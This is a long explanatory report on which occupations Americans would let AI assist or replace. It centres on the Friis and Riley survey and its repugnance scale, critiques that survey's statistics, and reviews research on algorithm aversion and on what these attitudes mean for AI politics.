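# Which jobs the public will let AI take, and how that shapes AI politics

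## What it means to accept AI in a job

People accept artificial intelligence (AI) in some jobs and refuse it in others, with file clerks and childcare workers near opposite ends of the range. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, who surveyed Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents would let AI take over the work of file clerks, especially if it outperformed them, but refused it for childcare workers even if it were better, faster and cheaper.

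People feel differently about AI sorting and retrieving records as a file clerk than about AI feeding, protecting and comforting small children as a childcare worker. Researchers have offered several explanations: people may doubt that AI can do the work, distrust algorithms in general, or believe a person ought to do certain work, and workers may fear for their livelihoods. It is less clear whether the difference matters for politics. Uneven attitudes might influence which uses of AI governments restrict, where a backlash begins, and who is willing to ally with people who want AI safety policy, meaning rules to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems.

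### Replacement, assistance and exposure

Replacement, or automation, means AI does the core tasks of a job in place of the worker. Assistance, or augmentation, means AI helps a worker who still does the job and is responsible for it. A parent might be glad for nursery staff to use AI to write daily reports but appalled by a nursery without staff. If a poll's only question is whether AI should have a role in childcare, the answers cannot distinguish these two opinions.

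An occupation is also a bundle of tasks, and people may want to hand some over to AI and keep the rest. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* that earlier research on automation focused on whole occupations and so missed how much more meaningful workers find some tasks than others in the same role. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers rated 844 tasks and welcomed automation for some of them, mainly because it would free time for more valuable work.

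Workers can also lose tasks to AI without losing their jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues describe opposing effects on demand for labour. AI can substitute for labour in certain tasks, which lowers demand for the occupation. But it may also make workers better at their remaining tasks, which raises demand for them, and a firm that becomes more productive may hire more people overall.

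Exposure, unlike acceptance, measures how far AI could do an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone wants it to. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, used two published exposure measures. One estimates whether a language model, alone or with additional software, could reduce the time an occupation's tasks take. The other matches AI applications to the abilities an occupation requires. Neither records whether any employer has deployed AI or cut a job.

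Yu's results also bear on the common argument that automation relieves people of dull, dirty and dangerous work. Across 754 US occupations, those more exposed to AI scored lower on those conditions. This is partly because current AI is strongest at desk work. Once Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the association shrank, and on the language-model measure it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Still, a high exposure score is poor evidence that people would be relieved to see a job automated. Actual use can also differ from what workers want. *Future of Work with AI Agents* found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, before today's much more capable agents.

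Nurses write up notes, answer patients' questions, wash people who cannot wash themselves and keep frightened people company. Language models can already draft notes and answer many questions, while bathing a patient takes a capable robot. Public acceptance does not seem to follow this difference closely. Respondents in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) rated relying on AI for medical advice, with no health professional involved, as only slightly more acceptable than relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent, including company and personal hygiene. They rated both as less acceptable than using AI to evaluate employees and decide promotions. Neither question was specifically about nurses, and both described replacement. The same respondents might have accepted software that drafts notes for a nurse to check and sign.

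### Citizen, customer, worker

A person's answer also depends on whether they are responding as a citizen, a customer or a worker. Citizens judge what society should allow, often for jobs they will never do and services they may never use. Customers weigh price, speed and quality for one purchase. Workers could lose income and status. The same person can answer differently in each role. For example, a nurse may think hospitals should always employ nurses, ask a chatbot about a rash at midnight, and want AI to take over the paperwork on the ward but not the decisions about patients.

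Yu notes that public judgments about which occupations suit robots differ from the preferences of the people who do the work. In one study Yu cites, assembly workers wanted relief from rushing and safety problems, but they valued physical and social parts of the job that an outsider might assume they wanted to lose.

People's general attitudes toward automation only partly predict what they say they would pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay for AI agents in everyday life and work. Respondents who favoured automation were more likely to offer some one-time payment, but among those willing to pay, the ones who favoured it more strongly did not offer significantly more.

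Workers can be eager users of AI and still worry about losing their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analyzed four waves of Gallup polling data collected between 2023 and early 2026. He found that employed Americans who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year.

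### Survey experiments and hypothetical answers

Much of the evidence on AI and jobs comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question and compare the answers. For example, one version might mention a human supervisor while the other does not. Because the two groups are otherwise alike, a gap in approval larger than chance would produce must come from mentioning the supervisor.

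Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked each time which system they would prefer to be evaluated by. In one pair, system A let AI decide alone and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants, while system B had a human decide after AI made suggestions and wrongly rejected about 30%. The systems also varied in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection and an independent audit for bias.

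Because the computer set each feature at random, Wang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one separately. Respondents were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision after AI suggestions than if the AI made it. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability by 28.5 points, a right to human review after rejection by 15.6, and a bias audit by 6.8. These figures are averages over everyone's choices, so they combine how many people care about a feature with how strongly they care, and they don't show what share of people hold a view.

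All of this evidence measures stated preferences (what people say they would choose) rather than revealed preferences (what their actual choices show). Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between the two in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*. Researchers can use surveys to ask about policies nobody has tried, which makes surveys almost unavoidable for a question like AI childcare. Their weakness is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they will do and what they then do. Older Americans' survey answers implied that poor health would raise their probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, but estimates based on actual decisions were smaller.

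Survey answers can differ from behaviour for several reasons. A hypothetical choice has no real consequences, so respondents may give the answer that sounds decent. They may also be guessing about a situation they have never faced, and a few lines of text leave out most of what would matter in a real decision. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) tested the match between answers and behaviour unusually directly in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers offering apprenticeships and recorded which applicants were invited. Eight weeks later they showed the same employers nearly identical profiles in a survey, which 480 completed. The survey results did not correspond well with the employers' earlier behaviour, even after excluding respondents who seemed careless or eager to look good.

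Other evidence is more favorable to surveys. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared hypothetical choices about which immigrants should receive citizenship with real naturalization decisions. When respondents judged two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects came within an average of 2 percentage points of the real ones. So a well-designed survey can closely match real behavior for at least some decisions. It is harder to know whether this holds for replacing a childcare worker with AI, because few people have faced that choice.

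Some job applicants have been able to choose between a human interviewer and an AI. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) reports a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Some applicants talked to a human recruiter, others talked to an AI voice agent, and a third group could choose between the two. In that third group, 78% chose the AI, according to Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025).

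The hiring experiment gives little reason to dismiss the objections in the poll. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs* reports that the jobs were mostly entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines paying $280 to $435 a month, and everyone in the experiment had already applied. More important, the AI only conducted the interview. Human recruiters assessed the results and made every hiring decision, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* The applicants accepted AI for one of the recruiter's tasks, with a human making the final decision, which is close to the arrangement the American job seekers preferred in the survey experiment.

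### The public mood in 2026

General polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In a Pew survey of 22–28 June 2026, 52% of adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, and nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023 (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The overall share has barely moved since, but concern among young adults has kept rising, and worry about job loss has also grown.

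Fear for one's own job has risen more recently. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of US workers polled by Gallup worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure was 13% in 2017, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026). Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults between 3 and 24 August, but only some were workers, so the margin of error for workers is wider than for the full sample. The worry was much more common among people aged 18 to 44 (34%) than among those 45 and over (19%).

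In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans had this worry. The poll covered 4,531 adults, with a margin of error of two points, according to The State of AI. Much of the gap between this 53% and Gallup's 27% comes from the wording, since Gallup asked workers only about their own jobs, while Reuters/Ipsos asked about the whole household.

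Americans tend to expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. The first Axios-CivicScience index, from an online poll of more than 7,300 adults between 1 and 26 October, put overall sentiment about AI at 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports that positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on growth, while negative answers led by 30.4 points on jobs.

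*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the research. Of those in work, 26% valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest cared most about purpose, the company of others or status. One worker in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. Workers may therefore lose more than money if AI takes their jobs.

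All these surveys cover attitudes to AI or work in general, so they can't show whether people would accept AI as a clerk but not as a childcare worker. People in a country where half the adults are uneasy about AI could still accept its use for filing.

### From attitudes to politics

The claim that uneven attitudes shape AI politics depends on a series of premises, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold. First, attitudes must differ between jobs by more than question wording would produce. Second, those differences must last as AI improves and people get used to it. Whether they last depends on the kind of resistance behind them. Performance-based resistance fades if AI does the job better or more cheaply, so it will not last, but principle-based resistance might, because it is opposition that remains however well AI does the job.

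To affect politics, lasting attitudes must also become political demands. People can prefer human childcare workers for decades without voting, striking or lobbying over it. Jacobs offers some evidence that feelings about work influence political views. Among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued work for more than money showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged". But the data show only an association, and believing the system is rigged is not the same as demanding a particular law.

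Governments then have to respond to such demands. They could choose compensation policy, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income, which makes up for job loss after it happens, or restriction policy, such as bans or staffing rules, which limits or slows the use of AI itself. Finally, the demands or the response must change which groups work together. For example, a nurses' union trying to keep AI off the wards might back the same bill as campaigners who want safety tests for the most capable models.

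## Which occupations Americans would hand over to AI

For their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley asked the same questions about 940 occupations to find out whether attitudes toward AI differ between jobs. They surveyed 2,357 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to the Harvard Business School article *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings.

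*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Respondents read an occupation's title and a standard description from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks entirely. They then answered the same questions for an imagined future in which AI "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost.

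Asking twice lets Friis and Riley separate two sources of resistance. Someone who refuses to let AI replace tax preparers today, but would accept a system that makes fewer mistakes and charges less, has performance-based resistance. Resistance is principle-based when someone refuses to let AI replace childcare workers even if it would do the job better and for less money.

With current AI, a majority supported replacement in 282 of the 940 occupations (30.0%). With the better and cheaper AI, that rose to 548 (58.3%). The job descriptions stayed the same, and only the imagined AI changed. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to replacement depends on what people think AI can do.

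Both percentages are shares of occupations, not workers. A rare occupation counts as much as cashiers, who number in the millions in the United States, so 58% of occupations could employ far more or far less than 58% of the workforce. Press accounts can obscure this when they describe the public as accepting automation in "30% of jobs".

In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, 94% of respondents supported assistance from current AI, and nearly 96% supported it from the advanced version. These figures can't be directly compared with the replacement figures, which are shares of occupations. Other surveys also support the general preference for assistance. The Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans are generally open to medical AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but want a human to review its work. In *What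 to Delegate, What to Preserve*, average trust in a team of humans and AI agents (3.43) was about the same as in human workers (3.41), and trust in AI agents alone was lower (3.02).

### The repugnance scale

A respondent who says no twice might think AI in that job is wrong, or might have another reason. Friis and Riley therefore also measured moral repugnance, the judgment that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Respondents rated seven statements about each occupation. One said the job should stay "off-limits to machines" however good AI gets, and another said they would feel betrayed to discover that AI was doing work in that job. Friis and Riley averaged each respondent's seven answers into a score from 1 to 7, then averaged those scores across everyone who rated the occupation.

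For each occupation, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average rating by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the actual ratings and seeing how much the average moves. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to hand to AI if the whole interval lay above 4.0, the neutral midpoint, as permissible if the whole interval lay below 4.0, and as ambivalent if the interval included 4.0.

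Americans found it repugnant to hand over about 12% of occupations, or roughly 113, to AI. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists the highest and lowest scores.

| Most repugnant | Average score (1–7) | Least repugnant | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
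| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Care and comfort explain some of the high scores, but judges decide disputes and athletes compete, so people may protect priests and athletes for different reasons. Funeral directors and artists also fall in the repugnant group. The low-scoring jobs aren't all routine. Biostatisticians need years of training, yet they score close to switchboard operators.

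The published statement about betrayal covers any use of AI, so part of a high score may reflect dislike of hidden assistance rather than replacement. For example, a person could feel betrayed to learn that a therapist used AI to write up notes, even though the therapist still did the job.

The repugnant group also accounts for only part of the refusals. Even when AI was better and cheaper, 41.7% of occupations lacked majority support for replacement, but only about 12% were repugnant. If every repugnant occupation also lacked a majority, that leaves about 30% in between, including bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators. Friis and Riley's two explanations don't fit this middle group very well, because better performance was not enough to win majority support, yet the average respondent did not find replacement repugnant.

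### Capable but unwelcome, welcome but not yet capable

Friis and Riley also compared repugnance with what AI can do and found two kinds of mismatch, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. In "moral friction zones", AI can do the work but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", people would accept AI but it cannot yet do the work, as with cashiers and conveyor operators.

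School psychologists interview children, interpret tests, write reports and advise parents, and language models can already do much of the reading and writing. A school that tried to replace its psychologist with AI might therefore face angry parents before it reached the limits of the software. By contrast, few customers would object on principle if a shop replaced its cashiers, but a machine would have to handle loose vegetables, damaged barcodes and people who need help with their bags.

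The capability data in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. Some occupations have probably left the latent zone because AI can now do them. Others may have entered the friction zone for the same reason, even if public opinion about what AI should do hasn't changed.

### Twenty-five ratings per job

Dividing 23,570 ratings by 940 occupations gives about 25 ratings each, a small sample for judging any single occupation. If half of all Americans would let AI replace a certain kind of worker, the share among 25 random respondents has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction. If 52% of respondents supported replacing court reporters, for example, true support could easily be anywhere from 32% to 72%.

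Friis and Riley's confidence intervals for their main results are much narrower, at 27.1–33.0% for current AI and 55.1–61.5% for advanced AI. But those intervals only reflect the number of occupations and ignore the uncertainty about whether each occupation has majority support. An occupation with true support of 45% would, by chance, show a majority in about 31% of surveys with 25 ratings.

The errors pull the share of occupations with majority support toward half, so they don't cancel out. With current AI, more occupations fall below the 50% line than above it, so chance errors move more of them above the line than below it. With advanced AI, the reverse is true. The 30% figure for current AI is therefore probably a little too high and the 58% figure for advanced AI a little too low, which means the real increase may be larger than the published one. For example, if true support followed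 a bell curve across occupations with a standard deviation of 15 points, the corrected figures would be about 26% and 60%.

The increase doesn't depend on the small number of ratings per job, because it draws on all 2,357 people, and the same people answered both questions. There is still reason for caution about its size, because Friis and Riley showed everyone the current version first and then the advanced one, rather than randomly assigning each person to one of them. People who get the same question again with one thing changed may feel that they ought to change their answer. The advanced version also described AI as both better and cheaper, so the results can't show which of the two mattered.

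The gap between the two ends of the repugnance scale is also too large for sampling error to explain. If individual scores for an occupation have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the average of 25 scores has a standard error of 0.36, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.5. Clergy and file clerks are 3.74 points apart, more than seven times that. But the order within the top five means very little. Clergy scored 0.05 points above childcare workers and 0.39 above athletes, and either gap could be chance. The most extreme of 940 scores also tend to be partly due to luck, so a repeat of the survey would probably put clergy a little lower.

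*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on how informative averages like these are. This is the study, also titled *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, in which people rated AI medical advice and robot care for an elderly parent. In it, 589 Americans each rated 12 out of 100 AI-related actions. Differences between the actions accounted for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. If occupations differed as much as those actions, real differences would account for about 94% of the variance in averages of 25 ratings. Occupations probably differ less, since the actions ranged from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Still, 25 ratings are enough to tell broad groups of occupations apart, even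 if they are too few to place a single occupation precisely.

The 12% figure is the least secure of the main results. Chance alone can't explain it, because the rule would wrongly class only about 2.5% of occupations as repugnant even if every one had a true score of exactly 4.0. But the figure depends on how many people Friis and Riley asked. With 25 ratings and the same standard deviation as before, an occupation needs an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 100 ratings, it needs only about 4.35. A larger survey could therefore classify more occupations as repugnant, and more as permissible, without any change in public opinion. The "sharply delimited moral frontier" that Friis and Riley describe may be a product of their rule, since the underlying scores may vary gradually.

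The small samples also weaken the examples of friction and latent zones. Many people may well object to AI school psychologists, given the high scores for therapists and childcare workers. But no occupation similar to fraud examiner is near the top of the published list, and a sample of about 25 people is weak evidence that the public rejects AI in that job.

### Who holds the resisted jobs

According to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, occupations that the public resists handing to AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many white and female workers. Because this finding compares large groups of occupations, errors about single jobs affect it less.

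Friis and Riley infer that public resistance to AI could widen economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. If resistance keeps AI out of certain occupations, the people in them keep their jobs and wages. Those people are already better paid on average, and they are more likely to be white and more likely to be female.

This inference holds only if public resistance protects jobs. Survey respondents can't stop an employer from buying software, and an employer may care more about its costs than about what the public finds repugnant. Occupations also vary widely around the averages. For example, childcare workers are near the top of the repugnance list and earn very little, while biostatisticians are near the bottom and earn good salaries. Even if public resistance keeps AI from replacing workers in an occupation, AI assistance could still change how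 many are employed and what they earn.

The respondents were judging other people's work, because Friis and Riley did not ask them how they would feel if AI replaced them in their own jobs. Riley warns that people may become less comfortable once replacement "actually starts happening".

### Reasons and conditions

Friis and Riley inferred people's reasons from changes in their answers and from the repugnance scale. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked for the reasons directly in *Why (Not) Use AI?*. They recruited 197 people online and described five AI systems to each. For 100 participants, the systems did the work of a lawyer, an elementary school teacher, an IT support specialist, a telemarketer and an official who interviews people to decide whether they qualify for government benefits. The other 97 judged five personal health tools, such as one that gives medical advice. Participants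 said whether each system should be developed and why, what would change their mind, and whether they would use it.

Mun and colleagues coded yes as 1 and no as −1 and reported the averages, so an average of −0.24 means that 38% said yes.

| AI doing the work of | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Benefits interviewer | 58% | 61% |
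| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

With 100 answers per job, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, half that of a single occupation in Friis and Riley's survey. The sample was not representative of the country, but the pattern is similar, with a technical job first and one that involves looking after children last. People's views as citizens and as customers can differ. Most participants thought someone should develop an AI telemarketer, but fewer than half would use it.

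Mun and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort participants' explanations into cost-benefit and rule-based reasons. Cost-benefit reasons concern outcomes, such as AI medical advice reaching more people. A reason was rule-based if it concerned whether the act itself is right, as when a participant called it immoral for AI to sell things. The researchers checked the model's sorting against 100 answers that people had classified.

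Cost-benefit reasons appeared in 91% of the explanations for IT support. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher, but even there they appeared in only 30% of explanations, followed by the lawyer at 22%. Participants who gave a rule-based reason were about 23 percentage points less likely to want a system developed, after the researchers accounted for other features of their answers. These results fit Friis and Riley's claim that principle matters most in the jobs people want to protect. They don't prove that principles cause the refusals, because someone who dislikes the idea of an AI teacher may look for a principle afterwards.

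When people named conditions for the five jobs, 45% of their answers mentioned effects on society and 43% mentioned how well the system works. One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. Another supported AI teachers but would change sides if schools used them to replace human teachers "to save money". That participant objected to replacing people to cut costs, although low cost was meant to make AI more attractive in Friis and Riley's advanced scenario.

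Worry about job losses doesn't fit easily into either of Friis and Riley's categories. It doesn't fade as AI improves, since a better AI lawyer would put more lawyers out of work. But someone can have this worry without thinking AI legal advice is wrong in itself, and the worry might disappear if the lawyers found other work or received generous compensation. In their survey, a person with this worry would refuse replacement twice but could still score low on repugnance. This worry may explain some of the 30% of occupations where replacement lacked majority support but wasn't repugnant.

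Other participants wanted to divide the work differently. One would accept an AI benefits interviewer if it only assisted, by reading and screening applications without deciding them. Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions when they asked academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI. One academic would let AI suggest the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because the lecture would then no longer be her contribution. A single score for "lecturer" can't show which parts of the job people would let AI do.

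Across all ten systems, participants said in only 7% of answers that nothing would change their minds. This may underestimate how many people hold fixed views, because Mun and colleagues asked them to complete a sentence with a condition, and most people will fill in a blank.

### Other surveys and other countries

*The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) found much firmer opposition. In representative samples of Americans, most opponents of AI said their views would not change even if it proved safe and beneficial. The survey covered AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. People's views on the four correlated strongly enough that a single underlying attitude could explain them.

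Both this result and Friis and Riley's can be true, although they seem to conflict. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most participants did not oppose using AI at all, so the people who would never change their minds were most of the opponents but a minority of all participants. Friis and Riley counted occupations where more than half of respondents supported replacement. For example, 45% of respondents might support replacement in an occupation, 25% might oppose it but accept it if AI improved, and 30% might oppose it regardless. Better AI would then raise support to 70%, giving the occupation majority support, although most of the original opponents would still object as strongly as before.

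*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people protect similar jobs when asked a different question. It asked how much of various activities they would hand to AI agents, and they were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. In that category, 31.8% of answers were for no automation at all, compared with 18.7% for personal finance. Yet 10.0% were for complete automation, about the same as for medicine and physical health (10.4%).

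*Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) asked 10,000 people, 500 in each country, how afraid they were, from 0 to 100, of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. Because Friis and Riley surveyed people in one of the more fearful countries, their percentages may not apply to others.

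Fears about some jobs were similar across countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17. The fear of AI judges fits the high repugnance score for administrative law judges in the United States. The result for religious workers is harder to reconcile with American views of clergy. After Dong and colleagues adjusted for how well people thought AI could match the traits each job requires, fear of AI religious workers did not differ reliably from fear of AI journalists. This may be partly because fear and repugnance are different reactions. A churchgoer might find an AI priest deeply wrong, or simply absurd, without fearing it.

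People can be relatively unafraid of AI and still refuse it for particular work, as in Japan. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed AI in child-rearing and interpersonal care and stressed that it was morally important to have humans in those roles.

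## Algorithm aversion and the human traits a job is thought to need

Some people who refuse to let AI take a job may distrust algorithms for any kind of work. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. A patient who picks a doctor over a diagnostic program that misses more tumors is not showing algorithm aversion, because the doctor performs better.

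Researchers have defined algorithm aversion in different ways, as *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* points out, and some reserve the term for cases where the algorithm is recognizably better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed the data behind a claim that people always prefer a human medical provider. People preferred the human when the two had equally good records, but they clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had outperformed the human. These data therefore show algorithm aversion only if the definition includes cases where the algorithm is just as good as the human.

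### From aversion to appreciation

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas were more accurate than the people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines why people so often choose the human forecaster anyway.

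In the first experiment, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw how 15 of their own did, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result.

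Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on their own predictions. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found this effect in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including two about airline traffic in which the human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Even among people who had seen the model beat the human, the effect was statistically clear in three of the four experiments. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small errors, but seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

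Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose judgment the algorithm would replace, though this rests on comparing two separate experiments. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

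Participants in the 2015 paper turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes. Those who had not seen it err usually chose it, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation*. The paper therefore doesn't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though writers have often cited it as proof that they do.

Logg and colleagues then tested how people treat identical advice from different sources. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that it came from other people and the rest that an algorithm had calculated it. They measured its influence as:

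weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to about 154 if they thought it came from people.

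Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann) explains that consumers think machines are capable of logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at work that people approach with feeling.

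But people can change their minds about how subjective a task is. Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes two Facebook ads for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the ad that presented objective data as the best way to choose whom to date. Clicking on an ad requires no commitment, so this is weak evidence about whom people would trust for dating advice. But it suggests that a task's description affects whether people think a machine is suited to it.

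### Capability and personalization

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to reconcile these findings. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they see the AI as more capable and think the task does not need personalization, meaning attention to one person's particular circumstances. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses.

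Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans, with d = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). Here d is the gap between the two average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of the AI is higher than about 61% of the ratings of the human at d = 0.27, and higher than about 31% of them at d = −0.50.

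The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations. These are its averages without eight outliers:

| AI's capability | Need for personalization | Average preference for AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 |
| High | High | −0.43 |
| Low | High | −0.36 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 |

The second row is the most relevant to jobs such as therapy. People preferred a human for the tasks in that row even though the AI seemed capable, so a more capable AI might not change their preference. However, the row includes only 27 results, and results vary widely around the averages. Even for tasks in the top row, the supplement's 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some new studies of such tasks would probably find a slight preference for humans.

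The supplement also tested a distinction close to Castelo and colleagues' by rating how analytical and how emotional each task was. No combination that included those ratings identified the tasks for which people preferred AI. How subjective a task seems may still affect trust, but it does not appear to be enough to predict when people will prefer AI.

According to MIT Sloan, coders rather than the original participants later rated each context for capability and personalization, so the framework links people's preferences to other people's beliefs about AI. The included articles date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot. Many tasks have probably moved from low to high capability since then. If the framework is right, people will now prefer AI for more of the impersonal tasks, but their preferences for personal tasks will have changed much less.

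*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results on consumers, found a smaller average aversion of d = −0.21. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. It was strongest toward AI with a physical body, whereas the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people appreciated robots more than disembodied algorithms. Because the average aversion is small and reverses for some tasks, a general dislike of machines does not explain well why Americans would hand over file clerks' work to AI but not childcare.

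### Rejecting advice and refusing a replacement

In a typical experiment on algorithm aversion, participants still make the final decision. They see an algorithm's estimate, give it as much weight as they like, and earn more if they are accurate. Because the task has a correct answer, researchers can show that people who ignore a better algorithm earn less. This is why Dietvorst and colleagues could write in their subtitle that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms.

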